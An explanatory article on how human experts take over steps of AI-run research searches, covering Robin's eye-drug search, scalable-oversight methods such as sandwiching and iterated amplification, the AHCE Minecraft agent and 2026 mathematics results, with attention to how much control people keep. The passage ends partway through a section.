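# Human experts as part of an AI's search: oversight when people do the steps the AI cannot

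## What does it mean for people to supply parts of an AI's search?

In artificial intelligence, search means generating possible steps towards a goal, judging them, and pursuing the promising ones until a solution is found. Chess programs search through moves, route planners through roads, and AI systems that do research through hypotheses and experiments. The system may be unable to do some steps because it can't physically run an experiment, lacks a fact that nobody has published, or is bad at a particular kind of judgement. One remedy is to pass those steps to human experts and continue the search with their answers. A search in which an AI does most steps and people do some is a *hybrid process*, and passing one step or subtask to a person is a *handover*.

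Hybrid processes matter for safety as well as results. A person who does part of the work might be well placed to notice when the rest goes wrong, or might see too little of the rest to understand what is happening.

### A search for an eye drug

Newell and Simon (1976), two founders of AI, described problem solving in their Turing Award lecture as generating possible solutions one after another until one passes the test that defines the problem. Time and computing power are limited, so the order of the attempts matters a lot, and they saw intelligence as "making wise choices of what to do next".

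Robin is a recent system that works this way. FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, built it from several language-model agents. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Robin* how they used it to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The *state* of a search is where it stands at a given moment, and Robin's began as little more than the name of the disease. Its literature agents reviewed 151 papers, and Robin proposed ten mechanisms that might drive the disease, each with a laboratory test. A language model then judged the proposals in pairs, and the wins and losses determined their ranking. The top-ranked idea was to make the cells behind the retina better at phagocytosis, the swallowing of debris.

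Robin then proposed and ranked 30 existing drugs. The researchers tested five in cell cultures, and one of them, Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, increased phagocytosis. Robin used the results to propose another batch. The researchers tested ten of those, and the best was ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor that doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. The cycle continues until a person decides that a candidate is satisfactory.

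Nine of the ten mechanisms went no further. Most branches of a larger search end this way, and the system has to return to an earlier state and try something else, so it helps to keep the whole tree of attempts. The AI Scientist, the system in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), keeps such a tree for machine-learning experiments. Each node holds an experimental plan and the code to run it, and the system extends several nodes at once. One stage ends when the training curves have converged and the code has run on at least two datasets. In *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026), a tree can grow to hundreds of nodes, each with a hypothesis and a score, and the model that picks the next direction works from a compact view of them.

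A bad proposal usually wastes one attempt, but a bad evaluation can misdirect every step after it. Evaluations of the same experiment can differ. Robin's data-analysis agent found that ripasudil raised phagocytosis 7.5-fold over the control, while a human analysis found 1.75-fold. Both figures favour the drug, so the search might well have gone the same way with either, but anyone deciding whether to pay for a clinical trial would want to know which is right.

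### Where a person can enter

A person can propose a direction, as the researchers did when they named the disease. A person can also judge a branch of the search, as the researchers did when they took the top five drugs from Robin's ranking. They had earlier asked experts to compare hypotheses in pairs so that the judge's instructions would reflect expert preferences. The resulting judge gave the same verdict on a repeated comparison 88% of the time, against 61% for the experts, though it could still be consistently wrong.

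People can also solve a subproblem outright. A human aligned the sequencing data from one of Robin's experiments to the reference genome before the AI analysed it. The Virtual Lab is a group of language-model agents that designed small antibody-like proteins. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a person set the agenda, fixed tool scripts and ran the validation.

People also supply facts that nobody wrote down. Robin suggested feeding the cells fluorescent fragments of photoreceptors, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because those were what they could get. Robin could not have learned from reading what one laboratory had available. People also did all of Robin's physical experiments, which are the most obvious human contribution.

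Finally, people specify the goal. Google Research says its AI co-scientist starts from a research goal that a scientist states in ordinary language. This contribution may be harder to replace than the others. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) argues that judging whether an AI's behaviour fits human intentions requires human grounding, particularly in unfamiliar situations where the AI cannot reliably infer what people want.

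People's contributions are easy to undercount. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) wrote in their announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, that humans carried out the physical experiments while the intellectual framework was "entirely AI-driven". But according to the Robin paper itself, people also chose the disease, cut the list to five, changed the assay material, prepared data and decided when to stop. These interventions are small, but several were choices about where the search should go. When *Nature* published the Robin and co-scientist papers in May 2026, Nature Asia reported that both teams stressed that a scientist would always be "in the loop". That phrase covers every kind of contribution above, but it also covers approving a finished output, which is a rather different role.

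Approval is the usual form of human involvement where AI does most of the work. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development, meaning that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out that this definition does not require the person to understand what they approve, and they call approval without comprehension "meaningless". That is a little strong, since a reviewer can reasonably accept a program that passes good tests without reading every line. But then the assurance comes from the tests, and the reviewer's approval adds little. Requiring human review can even do harm by giving false assurance when reviewers cannot check the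 work, a danger that *READY or Not* (2026) raises for companies that deploy AI agents. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) singles out two cases where this happens, when the agent works faster than reviewers can read and when it works outside their field.

A handover avoids some of this. The expert gets one bounded question in their own field and does the work themselves, and the search builds on the answer. But the expert has a narrow view of the search. Someone who does step 12 may never see step 30, whereas an approver can see the whole result, even if they take in little of it.

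### Scalable oversight with uneven skills

*Scalable oversight* is the research field that deals with supervising more work than people can check unaided. Bodkin and colleagues give two definitions of it. Dario Amodei and colleagues (2016) were concerned with making good use of limited human oversight when training AI. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, were concerned with supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. The earlier definition concerns a shortage of human attention and the later one a shortage of human ability, and a large AI-run search can suffer from both.

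Most proposed oversight methods assume that the supervisor is weaker than the AI. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) surveys the main ones: having AIs debate before a weaker judge, training a strong model on a weak supervisor's judgements, and breaking a hard question into parts people can handle, as amplification does. These are still mostly research proposals. As of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production.

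In a hybrid process, the AI may be a *superhuman system*, meaning that it beats the best people on the task as a whole, and still be worse than a competent specialist at certain steps. Bowman and colleagues' wording allows for this, since a system that outperforms people on "most" skills may be worse than them at a few. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, uses the term *amplified oversight* for combining people and AI to supervise systems that surpass experts.

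How much can a specialist contribute who could never do the whole task? Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, have a precise answer for one simple case. Their example is a cardiologist who cannot name a patient's disease but can state with confidence that it is not a disease of the heart. Take multiple-choice questions with $K$ options, each option belonging to a different specialty. For each question, pick one specialist at random and ask only whether their own option is correct. Usually the answer is no, which rules out one option. If the AI avoids the ruled-out option in a fraction $q$ of such cases, an unbiased estimate of its accuracy is

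$$(K-1)\,q-(K-2).$$

With four options and $q = 0.9$, the AI's accuracy is $3 \times 0.9 - 2 = 0.7$, and nobody had to know any of the correct answers. Experts who each know a fraction of a field can therefore together measure a system that none of them could match. The method needs more data, though. At 70% accuracy and four options, it takes nearly four of these "no" answers to match the statistical precision of one full answer. It also depends on the specialists being right, and it measures how often the AI errs without locating all the errors.

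In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed an earlier experimental design based on differences in skill, called *sandwiching*, and Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version the following year. The researcher picks a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary participants try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts mark the results at the end. The participants stand in for humanity facing a more capable AI in the future, except that here the experts can tell them afterwards whether they succeeded.

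In the simplified version, participants could only chat with the model, and answer keys replaced the experts. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY, which tests comprehension of stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per QuALITY question, which was not enough time to read the story.

| Share of answers correct | MMLU | QuALITY |
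|---|---|---|
| People alone, five-minute limit on QuALITY | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model, same limit | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, published estimates without the limit | 90% | 94% |

People using the model scored higher than the model alone and higher than they did unaided. But the experiment was small, with four participants per task after the researchers dropped one from each group who had outscored the model without its help. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which people supervising a superhuman system could not expect.

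The confidence ratings are more worrying. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. A well-calibrated person's answers at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. On MMLU, access to the model raised participants' average confidence from 54% to 80%, and their average calibration error doubled from 6 to 12 percentage points. On QuALITY, average calibration error fell from 17 to 7 points. When the group's combined MMLU answer had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was correct 81% of the time.

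Sandwiching is now mostly of historical interest here. The model dates from 2022, and a later study, *Confirmation bias* (2025), found that giving human judges specially designed help had no overall advantage over letting them freely question an already accurate model. Sandwiching also requires someone better than the model at the whole task to mark the results, and by definition no such person exists for a superhuman system. In a hybrid process, the experts work inside the search, on the steps where they are still better than the AI.

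### A chain of forty steps

A made-up example shows how much a few weak steps can matter. Suppose a research project consists of 40 steps, all of which must succeed. The AI gets 37 of them right 99.5% of the time each and the remaining 3 only 60% of the time. Its chance of completing the project is

$$0.995^{37} \times 0.60^{3} \approx 0.83 \times 0.22 \approx 0.18.$$

Now let people do the three weak steps, at 95% reliability:

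$$0.995^{37} \times 0.95^{3} \approx 0.83 \times 0.86 \approx 0.71.$$

Handing three steps to people raises the project's chance of success from 18% to 71%. If people did all 40 steps, with a 95% chance of success at each, they would finish the project only about 13% of the time. The AI in this example is therefore better than people at the project as a whole, but much worse at three of its steps.

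The calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a failure at one step doesn't make failure at another more likely. That assumption is false if ten steps rely on the same mistaken premise, or if the expert and the AI both learned an error from the same literature.

It also assumes that nobody repairs anything, which is odd because a search consists mostly of abandoning failures and trying again. If the AI made one more independent attempt whenever it failed at a weak step, its reliability there would rise from 60% to 84%, and the project's chance of success would rise to about 49% with no human help. To do this, the AI would have to recognise its failures.

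It also assumes that the right three steps go to people, that each question contains what the expert needs, and that the AI uses the answer as the expert meant it.

The first of three things therefore in doubt is whether the AI can find its weak steps. If it hands over three of its strong steps by mistake and keeps the weak ones, the project's chance of success falls to about 16%, slightly lower than with no people involved. The rule that decides who does which step therefore matters as much as the experts' skill.

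The steps that nobody hands over can also go wrong. Even with perfect experts, the project's chance of success could not exceed 83%, because at least one of the other 37 steps fails in 17% of cases. If the AI were 98% reliable on each of those steps instead of 99.5%, a difference that would be hard to spot at any single step, the hybrid's chance of success would drop from 71% to 41%.

The last is control of the whole process, which the calculation does not include. Controllability is people's ability to set the aim of a process, see what it is doing, redirect it and stop it. Doing three of the forty steps does not by itself give people this ability, because an expert could answer three well-posed questions correctly and never find out what the project was for.

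## How can a problem be divided between an AI and human experts?

The forty-step example assumed that someone had already divided the project into steps, and that each step made sense to the person who received it. Researchers have tried assigning the division to a person who watches the search, a programmer who decides everything beforehand, a person who breaks up questions for AI assistants, and, recently, the AI itself.

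### Steering a search that is already running

Around 2000, researchers at Mitsubishi Electric and elsewhere began building optimisation programs that a person could steer. *Human-Guided Search* (Klau, Lesh and colleagues, 2003) surveys the results. One program planned routes to deliver as many packages as possible within a maximum driving distance. Another rearranged network diagrams so that fewer lines crossed. A computer can score any one solution quickly, but there are far too many to try them all. People can sometimes see where a solution is weak, and they often know things about the real problem that they can't put into a scoring rule.

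The screen shows one current solution. The user can change it by hand, go back to an earlier one, or start a search algorithm and stop it at any moment. To direct the algorithm, the user gives each element of the solution, such as a customer on the route, a high, medium or low *mobility*. The algorithm can directly move only high-mobility elements. Medium-mobility elements may shift as a result, but low-mobility elements must stay where they are.

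For example, a computer might rearrange seven items in a row by swapping neighbours. If the third item has low mobility, the fifth and sixth medium, and the rest high, the third item stays fixed. The two items to its left can stand in either order, and the four to its right can take 12 orders, because the fifth and sixth can never pass each other. The search is therefore limited to $2 \times 12 = 24$ of the 5,040 possible arrangements. (Klau and colleagues give 12, apparently counting only the right-hand side.) Similarly, someone who can see that half of a delivery route is good can freeze it so that the computer searches only the other half.

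The best of the general algorithms was tabu search, which repeatedly takes the best available move, even one that makes the solution worse, and temporarily forbids moves that would undo it. Four students, after two to four hours of training, guided it for ten minutes at a time. Unguided, tabu search took an average of 61 minutes to match their delivery routes and 79 minutes to match their diagrams. The benefit was uneven, though, and after an hour the unguided search had beaten the students' ten-minute result on 12 of 20 delivery problems. Computers in 2003 also did far less in an hour than they do now, and Klau and colleagues left open whether guidance would matter more or less as algorithms got faster.

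Dividing the work is fairly simple in guided search. The user sees the whole problem, so no context is lost. The frozen and unfrozen parts belong to one solution, so there are no separate answers to combine. Mistakes need not accumulate either, because the computer scores every new solution and the user can always go back to an earlier one.

This approach limits the size of the problem because everything has to fit on a screen, and none of the programs handled more than several hundred elements. Users also have to make sense of what they see, and they found it hard to guide the search on a simplified protein-folding problem. The protein-folding program, running by itself, found new best solutions to the three longest benchmark problems in the literature. It used a type of move that the researchers had invented to make editing by hand less tedious, so the human contribution in that case came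 before the search began.

### Calling a person as a subroutine

In *human computation*, a program runs the process and calls on people to do particular steps, much as it would call a subroutine. In *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, Yampolskiy mentions a cheque-cashing system in which workers compared a customer's photograph with the one on file. The programmer decides in advance which steps go to people, and the workers don't need to know about the rest of the process.

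Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, turned this arrangement into a mathematical model. They took a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, and added a *human oracle* that answers the machine's questions. The model doesn't describe how the person reaches an answer. Theorists of debate between AIs later used a similar device. In the simplest version of Shahaf and Amir's model, every answer is correct and takes one unit of time. Yampolskiy describes refinements in which the time depends on the length of the question, the person is right only with some probability $p$, or a reward improves the person's performance.

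The model measures the human share of the work by keeping it separate from the machine's. The cost of solving a problem of size $n$ is a pair,

$$\langle T_{\text{human}}(n),\; T_{\text{machine}}(n) \rangle,$$

and two ways of solving the same problem can have very different pairs. Crouser, Ottley and Chang (2013), in *Balancing Human and Machine Contributions in Human Computation Systems*, give an example that they take from Shahaf and Amir. Each of $n$ items has a numerical value. Items above some unknown threshold belong to class 1 and the others to class 0, and a person can classify any item on sight. If the person classifies them all, the human cost is $n$. But the machine can first sort the items by value and ask about the middle one. If the person answers "1", everything above it is also a 1, and the next question concerns the middle of the lower half. The human cost falls to about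 $\log_2 n$, while the machine's rises to about $n \log n$ for the sorting. With 1,000 items, the person answers ten questions instead of a thousand.

Asking fewer questions makes each answer more important. Suppose the person is right 95% of the time. If they classified 1,000 items separately, they would get about 50 wrong. With ten questions, the chance that every answer is right is $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$, and a wrong answer to the first question can mislabel up to half the items. Asking three people each question and taking the majority answer would require 30 answers, but it would raise the chance of a perfect result to about 93% if their mistakes are independent.

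Supplying the context for a question also adds work. In the model, an oracle may remember the conversation, or the machine may have to resend it each time. If each of 40 questions builds on all the earlier ones and goes to a new person, those people must read $1 + 2 + \dots + 40 = 820$ passages in total, while one person who remembered the earlier passages would read 40. Human computation works best when a question makes sense by itself, like a comparison of two photographs.

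Crouser and colleagues note that people also get tired and bored, which a fixed $p$ does not capture, and that a person may want more information before answering, whereas an oracle can only answer what it receives. In *Generalized Task Markets for Human and Machine Computation*, Shahaf and Horvitz (2010) had a program decide which translation subtasks to send to people and which to machines, and they analysed how hard this planning is. Combining the answers is the easy part of most such systems, because the programmer has written the rule for it in advance. Writing that rule in advance can be harder for research, where the right way to combine results may depend on what they turn out to be.

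### Splitting questions for AI assistants

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes *iterated amplification*, a way to produce training data for tasks too large for a person to perform or judge. The paper's example is choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. An AI trained to imitate human judgement would repeat human mistakes, and seeing how a design turns out takes about ten years. Here, $H$ is the person and $X$ is the model in training.

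1. Give $H$ a question $Q$. $H$ writes a subquestion, and $X$ answers it. After a fixed number of these exchanges, $H$ writes an answer $A$ to the original question.
2. Use the records of many such sessions to train another model, $H'$, to imitate $H$'s part, which is choosing subquestions and combining the answers.
3. Answer a much larger set of questions in the same manner, with $H'$ in place of $H$, and store each question with its final answer.
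4. Train $X$ to produce those final answers directly from the questions.
5. Go back to step 1 with the improved $X$. (In practice, all the steps run at the same time.)

At first $X$ answers at random, so $H$ can answer only questions that a person could answer without help. Once $X$ has learned those answers, $H$ can use them to answer slightly harder questions, and the process repeats with harder questions each time. For the transit system, $H$ might ask which design is more useful, what each costs and what could go wrong. Weighing the replies involves value judgements, such as how much inconvenience a saving is worth, and the hope is that $X$ also learns these from $H$.

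Here the person plans and the machine fills the gaps, whereas in human computation the machine runs the plan and people fill the gaps. The finished $X$ also answers without consulting anyone, possibly by methods nothing like $H$'s, so whether people would control it is a separate question. But the method depends heavily on assumptions that a hybrid process also needs.

$H$ must be able to split a question without taking in everything it concerns. Given a hundred-page design document, $H$ would look at small parts and delegate questions about still smaller parts. $H$ must also be able to combine the answers. Christiano and colleagues argue that this is easier than it sounds, because the collaboration need not be efficient. If ten copies of $X$ under $H$'s direction do 10% better than one copy, $X$ can still learn from the result. They add that human organisations often outperform individuals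 despite office politics and conflicting incentives, which copies of $X$ would not have. The argument is fair for some tasks, though organisations also fail in ways that no member intended or noticed.

Finally, errors must not accumulate. Suppose each question splits into three, down to three levels below the original, for a total of $1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40$ questions. If each question is handled correctly 99% of the time and any mistake spoils the result, the final answer is right with probability $0.99^{40} \approx 0.67$. One more level brings the total to 121 questions and lowers the probability to about 0.30. Errors need not spread this badly, because a decomposition can include checks. In one of Christiano and colleagues' tasks, finding the shortest path through a network, the procedure tests whether a proposed first step is next to the starting point and returns a question mark if it is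 not.

Their five test tasks were all of this kind, small puzzles with exact answers. In one, $X$ had to find where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same shuffle. The decomposition was to find where half the repetitions would take the item, then apply the other half from there. $X$ learned all five tasks, with at worst a modest slowdown compared with ordinary training on correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 sample decompositions per task, whereas ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers. Accuracy fell slightly with depth, as the calculation above would suggest.

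However, a hand-written algorithm played $H$ in every experiment. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments therefore provide no evidence about whether people can split up real problems. Even so, many of the schemes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) build on the idea.

### Early tests with people

*Factored cognition* is the idea that a group can do complex thinking even if each member sees only a small piece of it. The research organisation Ought (2020) tested this with short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each human participant judged one step of an argument without seeing the review or the other steps. Participants did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones when they had no supporting argument to inspect, but they did better with one or two levels of argument, so judging the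 pieces gave some information about the whole. However, their judgements varied so much that the result depended on how Ought chose to combine them.

OpenAI tried a larger task the following year. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained the language model GPT-3 to summarise short sections of a novel, then to summarise those summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. The people who wrote and compared summaries for the training had not read the entire books. The experiment showed that people can supervise a task that covers far more text than they read. The final summaries were sensible but usually worse than those written by people who had read the book, matching their quality for about 5% of the books. A likely reason is that the early rounds of summarising drop details that seem trivial in chapter 2 but matter in chapter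 30.

Both experiments are now out of date, because current models can take in a whole novel at once and nobody needs to divide that task any more. Today, people are needed more often because a model lacks knowledge than because the material is too long for it to read.

### An agent that questions its expert

*Requesting Expert Reasoning* (Wang, He and Lu, February 2026) describes AHCE, a system in which an agent playing Minecraft consults an experienced player when it gets stuck. Minecraft is a video game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. The agent lacks some facts, such as that mining stone requires a pickaxe, and some know-how, such as digging down to find stone.

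The agent has a language model that breaks a task into subtasks and a separate controller that carries them out using only what is visible on the screen. Wang and colleagues based it on an earlier agent but removed that agent's store of past solutions, so it had to plan everything from scratch. It completed all the easy tasks but only 10% of attempts at the hard ones, which take six to nine steps and include crafting a stone pickaxe. It would try to mine stone with bare hands, or search for wood in a desert until time ran out.

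A subtask counts as failed when it exceeds a limit on the number of actions. The agent first tries to correct itself. After more than three failures in a row, it hands over to a dialogue module, which is another language model. The module writes out its reasoning about the problem and sends the expert a question. It adds the expert's typed reply to its notes, then either sends another question or writes a corrected plan, which is added to the planner's instructions. Some advice can also trigger a ready-made manoeuvre. For example, "get out of the desert" makes the agent walk straight ahead for ten seconds.

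The module learned its dialogue policy, meaning when to ask, what to ask and when to stop, by reinforcement learning. It made several attempts at each training problem, and the training compared each attempt's score $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training made attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. The training problems came from MuSiQue, a collection of questions that each require several facts to answer, and had nothing to do with Minecraft. Anything the module learned from them was therefore a general skill of finding missing information and putting it together.

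Wang and colleagues recruited ten people who had played Minecraft before to serve as the experts, and each went through all 15 tasks. Having played before is a weak standard for expertise, but it was evidently enough for these tasks. The comparison conditions included the agent alone and a setup in which the expert read the agent's action log and wrote advice, which the agent used without the dialogue module. They ran the full system with two sizes of language model in the dialogue module.

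| | Success, medium tasks | Success, hard tasks | Human time, hard tasks | Human share of total time, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 64% | 10% | none | 0% |
| Expert reads log, raw advice | 86% | 68% | 310 s | 20.5% |
| Dialogue, smaller model (7 billion parameters) | 94% | 78% | 122 s | 9.2% |
| Dialogue, larger model (32 billion parameters) | 96% | 82% | 79 s | 6.3% |

Wang and colleagues describe the gains as 32% and nearly 70%, but these are percentage points. The success rate on hard tasks rose about eightfold.

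Most of that rise came from having an expert at all. Raw advice raised the agent's success rate from 10% to 68%, and the learned dialogue added another 14 points. If the 15 tasks divide evenly by difficulty, each success rate is based on 50 attempts, so those 14 points are seven more successes, which could be partly luck. The saving in human time, almost three quarters, is more impressive. We can't tell from the experiment which part of the module produced these gains, because in the dialogue condition the expert answered a specific question instead of reading a log, and a language model also turned the reply into an orderly plan.

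Wang and colleagues also argue that only a human expert can currently fill this role, since a game wiki can't be used to notice that an agent is wandering on the surface and tell it to dig. They did not test this claim by using a wiki or a stronger language model to answer the module's questions. Their results show that this agent needed help and that people could provide it in just over a minute per hard task.

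Waiting longer before asking for help saves human time only up to a point. On the stone pickaxe task, having the agent ask after three failures instead of one cut the human share of the total time from nearly 30% to about 10%. Beyond three failures, the success rate dropped sharply because the agent had often got into a position it could not recover from.

### When the division itself goes wrong

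A search can reach a wrong result even when the experts answer every question correctly. Suppose one engineer estimates the cost of a new transit line, assuming that it crosses the river by bridge. Another forecasts its passengers, assuming a tunnel with a station under the old town. Both may be right, but the combined figures describe a line that nobody has proposed. Neither engineer can see the mismatch, and whoever combines the answers sees two reasonable numbers. Passing the assumptions along with the numbers would help, but it is hard to know beforehand which assumptions matter, and passing along everything brings back the problem of the 820 passages.

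Asking experts clear questions can work better than giving them the AI's full history. In the AHCE experiment, experts who read the agent's whole log took longer than those who answered the module's questions, and the agent did worse with the log readers' advice.

A badly posed question is also dangerous because the expert has little else to go on. If an agent in a desert asks which trees give the best wood, a player who sees only that message may well give an accurate but useless reply. Someone who knew where the agent was would tell it to leave. An expert must therefore be able to reject the question or ask one back, which a human oracle in Shahaf and Amir's sense cannot do. AHCE's experts could type whatever they liked, but they still depended on the module's message to include the agent's location.

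Mistakes are hardest to catch when nobody asks about them. AHCE calls for help after repeated timeouts, which works in Minecraft because failure is obvious when the pickaxe doesn't appear. A research agent that misreads the units in a data file gets a plausible number and continues without timing out, so no expert is called. In human computation, the programmer has to foresee where such mistakes will happen. In amplification, $H$ can ask in general terms what might go wrong, but then depends on $X$ to think of it. In guided search, the user can step in without being asked, but only because the whole problem is on the screen.

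## What do human experts contribute to AI-run research today?

The Minecraft experiment was simple enough for Wang and colleagues to time the human part to the second. In real research, people and models exchange messages and files for days, and the public usually learns who did what from whoever announces the result. Still, several projects from 2026 were described in enough detail to identify which steps people did, and sometimes why they did them.

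### Choosing the problem

Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician is a team of language-model agents for research in mathematics. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) reports the system's score on a benchmark and describes how mathematicians used it. People did much more in those uses than in the benchmark test.

The system solved 23 of the 48 problems (48%) in FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress. This was a record at the time; the system's underlying language model had scored 19% by itself. Normally the system starts by discussing the problem with its user and asks for help when it gets stuck, but the developers switched off both steps for the benchmark. Epoch's staff typed in each problem, and the agents had up to 48 hours to return one final answer.

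Nobody helped during the test, but people had already done the first step, coming up with the problems. In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a mathematician who wrote for Tier 4 describes the job as inventing questions that a professional would work on or give to an advanced postdoc. This is hard to do well, and *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The 48% is only approximate, because Epoch released the corrected set in June 2026, a month after the co-mathematician's result.

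A working mathematician rarely starts with such a finished question. In Zheng and colleagues' example session, the user uploads a paper about the largest sofa that fits around the corners of a corridor, and asks for a project on open variants of the problem. The coordinating agent asks which variant, and whether the user wants to prove that a known bound is the best possible or would accept any new bound. Other agents start work only after the user has edited and approved the proposed goals.

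Semon Rezchikov, an early user, refined a technical question from his own research in a similar way. He supplied papers until he and the system had settled on exactly what to prove, and the system then found a key lemma whose proof survived careful checking. Another early user, Gergely Bérczi, wrote a note with the background to several conjectures, the known methods and some directions to try. The agents noticed that one conjecture was false in the two smallest cases and changed its statement before looking for a proof.

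Zheng and colleagues built the system to help mathematicians with their work, so it takes its problems from them. Marc Lackenby, a third early user, asked what the point would be of having it solve "a problem that I have no idea about". None of this shows that an AI couldn't choose its own problem.

OpenAI divides the work in the same way. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Fortune (2026) contrasts the intern with OpenAI's target for March 2028, an automated researcher that could set its own questions.

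OpenAI also sorted its coding agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI measured output in tokens, the fragments of text a model produces. Deciding what to work on takes a few sentences, while the code for it can take thousands of lines.

### Controlling the search

A person can also leave all the technical work to the AI and only tell it how to search. *New lower bounds for the degree/diameter problem* (Mizuno, 2026) gives an unusually full record of this.

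Suppose an airline network must let passengers get from any airport to any other in at most five flights, with at most 12 direct routes from each airport. How many airports can it have? Mathematicians call this the degree/diameter problem, and they write $N(12,5)$ for the largest possible number. Nobody knows it, but anyone who constructs a network proves that the number is at least that large. Mizuno's networks gave

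$$N(12,5) \ge 34{,}992, \qquad N(16,5) \ge 147{,}456,$$

up from 29,621 and 132,496.

He found them in a six-day conversation with ChatGPT in an ordinary web browser, in May 2026. The construction starts with a small network of 144 points, each with four connections. It replaces each point with $q^5$ copies, and each copy has a position $x$ made up of five coordinates, in an arithmetic that has only $q$ numbers. Every connection in the small network has a label $t$, which comes with a fixed matrix $A_t$ and a fixed vector $b_t$. To travel along it, one picks any of the $q$ numbers, $\lambda$, and moves from position $x$ to $A_t x + \lambda b_t$. Four connections with $q$ choices each give every point $4q$ neighbours. After five steps along a route with label sequence $w$, the position is

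$$x_5 = A_w x_0 + M_w(\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_5)^{T},$$

where $A_w$ and $M_w$ depend only on the labels. If $M_w$ is invertible, some choice of the five $\lambda$s leads to any position at all. It is therefore enough to check two things by computer: that a five-step route that never doubles straight back joins any two points of the small network, and that $M_w$ is invertible for every such label sequence. With $q = 3$ the network has $144 \times 3^5 = 34{,}992$ points, and with $q = 4$ it has $144 \times 4^5 = 147{,}456$.

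As far as the transcript shows, Mizuno suggested none of these components. He set the goal of a new record, asked for an idea not essentially contained in the literature, and told ChatGPT not to search the web while looking for one. In round 3 he objected that local improvements were unlikely to produce a good network. In round 22 he asked for ideas with a reason to expect success before trying them. In round 23 he wrote "please devise a new principle", and ChatGPT replied with the one above. Much later, when the search for better versions had become trial and error, he asked ChatGPT to pause and review its direction. Two rounds after that he repeated his demand for a mathematical reason, and the 144-point network appeared in the following round.

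It's tempting to conclude that he kept rescuing the model from dead ends. His own count of the prompts makes that less clear.

| Type of prompt | Number |
|---|---|
| Setting a goal | 3 |
| Asking for an explanation or a file | 5 |
| Asking to continue, with nothing added | 31 |
| Asking to continue, with a constraint added, changed or relaxed | 13 |

The first complete record-breaking network appeared in round 36, after eight consecutive prompts that amounted to "please continue", which a short script could have sent. The 13 prompts with new constraints would be harder to replace, but Mizuno ran no comparison without them and doesn't claim that they caused the discovery. He also ran other ChatGPT sessions on the problem for part of the time and could not rule out that information passed between sessions.

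Mizuno explains the division with a working hypothesis that the model searches within the problem, while a person adjusts the search's direction and standards from outside. Zheng and colleagues give a reason a person might have to do this: in their experience, when agents run into a difficulty not anticipated in the plan, they are far worse than people at judging what to do next.

But other recent results involved less control, or a different kind. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) describes AI-guided proofs in Banach space theory, a branch of analysis, for which no mathematician supplied the next lemma or chose how to use each intermediate observation. Mizuno compares his case with other results obtained through ordinary chat. In some, people gave the model concrete mathematical pointers, and in at least one, the person only posed the problem, asked the model to continue and had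 it confirm that the answer was correct.

### What counts as an intervention?

OpenAI has published a figure that covers many more tasks. Over six months, more than half of its agents' successful tasks that would take a person an estimated 4–8 hours "involved 1 or more interventions". An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the figure excludes tasks with uncertain outcomes.

OpenAI doesn't define "intervention" where it gives the figure. The word could mean a new research direction, a correction to one line of code, or a message saying "please continue". The category "one or more" also groups tasks that had one intervention with tasks that had twenty.

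The figure covers only successful tasks, so it can't show whether the interventions helped. Suppose researchers intervene in 80 of 100 tasks, and 40 of those succeed. They leave the other 20 alone because everything is going well, and 18 succeed. Interventions occurred in 40 of the 58 successes, or 69%, even though the tasks without them succeeded far more often. The interventions didn't necessarily do harm, since people tend to step in when something is going wrong. To measure their effect, OpenAI would have to know how the same tasks would have gone without them.

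OpenAI's own reading is that agents "still require significant human steering", especially on more complex tasks. That may well be right, and it is a notable admission from a company announcing a milestone in automation. But we can't tell from the number alone how much steering people did, or what kind.

### Filling a gap that the AI can see

Lackenby's case comes closest to the kind of handover described in earlier sections. He gave the co-mathematician an open question from the Kourovka Notebook, a long-running collection of problems in group theory. Mathematicians often describe a group by a list of rules, called relations, that its elements obey. The question was whether every finite group has a description in which deleting any one relation would make the group infinite.

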